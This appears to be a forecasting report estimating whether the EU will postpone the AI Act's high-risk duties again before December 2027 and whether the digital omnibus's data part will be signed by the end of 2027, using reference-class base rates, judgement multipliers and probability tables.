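### A second postponement of the high-risk duties before 2 December 2027: 27%

A new law counts only if it moves the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems beyond 2 December 2027 and the co-legislators sign it before that date. Exemptions for particular products and softer guidance don't count.

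Of the nine sets of postponed duties that have run their course, five were postponed again. Three of those five (medical devices, laboratory tests and supplier checks) already had a second proposal one year before the new date. The AI Act has none. Of the six cases that also had none at that point, two received a late second postponement, on deforestation and on insurers' capital. With the correction, this becomes 3 of 8, or 37.5%, which is odds of 0.6.

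Late technical standards raise the odds of a delay by half, because companies still depend on work that others haven't finished, as they did under the deforestation and medical devices laws.

Political considerations halve the chances of a further delay to the AI Act's central duties. Commissioners now answer calls for new AI rules by pointing to the Act, and a further delay would undercut that answer. It would also widen the permanent exemption for systems already on the market, the main target of criticism in Soares (2026), *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Both this halving and the other multiplier are judgements.

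The odds become 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, or a 31% chance of a proposal in time. The co-legislators signed 14 of the 16 earlier postponements before the old date, so the chance that they sign this one in time is 31% × 88% = 27%.

| Reference class | Postponed again | Starting rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second proposal a year before the new date | 2 of 6 | 37.5% | 27% |
| All nine sets of duties | 5 of 9 | 55% | 41% |
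| Products and supply chains | 4 of 4 | 83% | 69% |
| Financial rules | 1 of 5 | 29% | 20% |

The 69% estimate is too high. The history of those four laws already includes dependence on outside bodies, so the extra 50% for late standards counts that dependence twice. Also, three of the four laws had their second proposal by this stage.

The digital package could include a postponement, but sources differ on when it will appear. One law firm's summary of the 2027 programme gives early 2027, while Daily Baltic gives the middle of the year. The AI omnibus took 7.6 months from proposal to signature, so a package moving at that speed would have to be proposed by mid-April to be signed in time. A separate proposal that only moved the dates could wait until September, since the median postponement took two and a half months. If the Commission has proposed nothing by the end of October 2027, the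 forecast should fall below 5%. If it proposes only a change of date by September, the forecast should rise to about 90%.

Whether the duties for AI in regulated products will be postponed is a separate question. They start in August 2028, so the Commission would have eight more months to act.

### The data part of the digital omnibus by 31 December 2027: 35%

The data omnibus proposed in November 2025 will be 25 months old at the end of 2027. Of the 29 digital files, 12 were law by that age, so the base rate for the co-legislators signing the omnibus by then is 41%. None of the 29 had passed by the omnibus's current age, so the rate needs no correction for the time already elapsed.

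A second estimate comes from how long earlier laws took to be signed once both the Council and Parliament had positions. The Council already has its position, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Parliament should have one in February 2027, with trilogues to follow. From that stage, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act each took about nine months, the GDPR ten and the AI Act twelve. Three of the five were therefore signed within about nine months, which becomes 57% after the correction.

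| Parliament adopts its position | Chance | Signature by 31 December 2027 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of March 2027 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| April to July 2027 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Later or never | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 34.5% |

All the chances in this table are judgements, and the 50% was reached by starting from the 57%. Parliament's timetable could easily slip. Its political groups were still far apart in October, and on 19 November a coalition of campaign groups again urged lawmakers not to trade away citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

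The Council's position is more secure. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but they hold only about a fifth of the EU's population, well short of a blocking minority. However, governments rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their cookie choices once in the browser, the one part that civil society had welcomed. If Parliament defends that plan, negotiators will have a substantive dispute to settle in the trilogues, without an approaching deadline like the one that forced agreement on the AI omnibus.

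Other reference classes give these rates before any judgement:

| Reference class | Law by 25 months | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital regulations | 10 of 21 | 48% |
| All digital files | 12 of 29 | 41% |
| Files on personal data (GDPR, ePrivacy, health data) | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Laws that the co-legislators changed heavily | 0 of 5 | 14% |

The heavily changed laws show that this file could also change a lot, although nobody can yet know whether it will. The forecast that it will be law by 31 December 2028 rises to about 80%. Of the 29 digital files, 20 (69%) were law within three years, and the Council's early position justifies a higher figure, though how much higher is a matter of judgement.

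The forecast for 2027 depends mainly on when Parliament holds its plenary vote. It rises to 50% if the vote comes by the end of March, and falls close to zero if Parliament goes into its summer break without a position.
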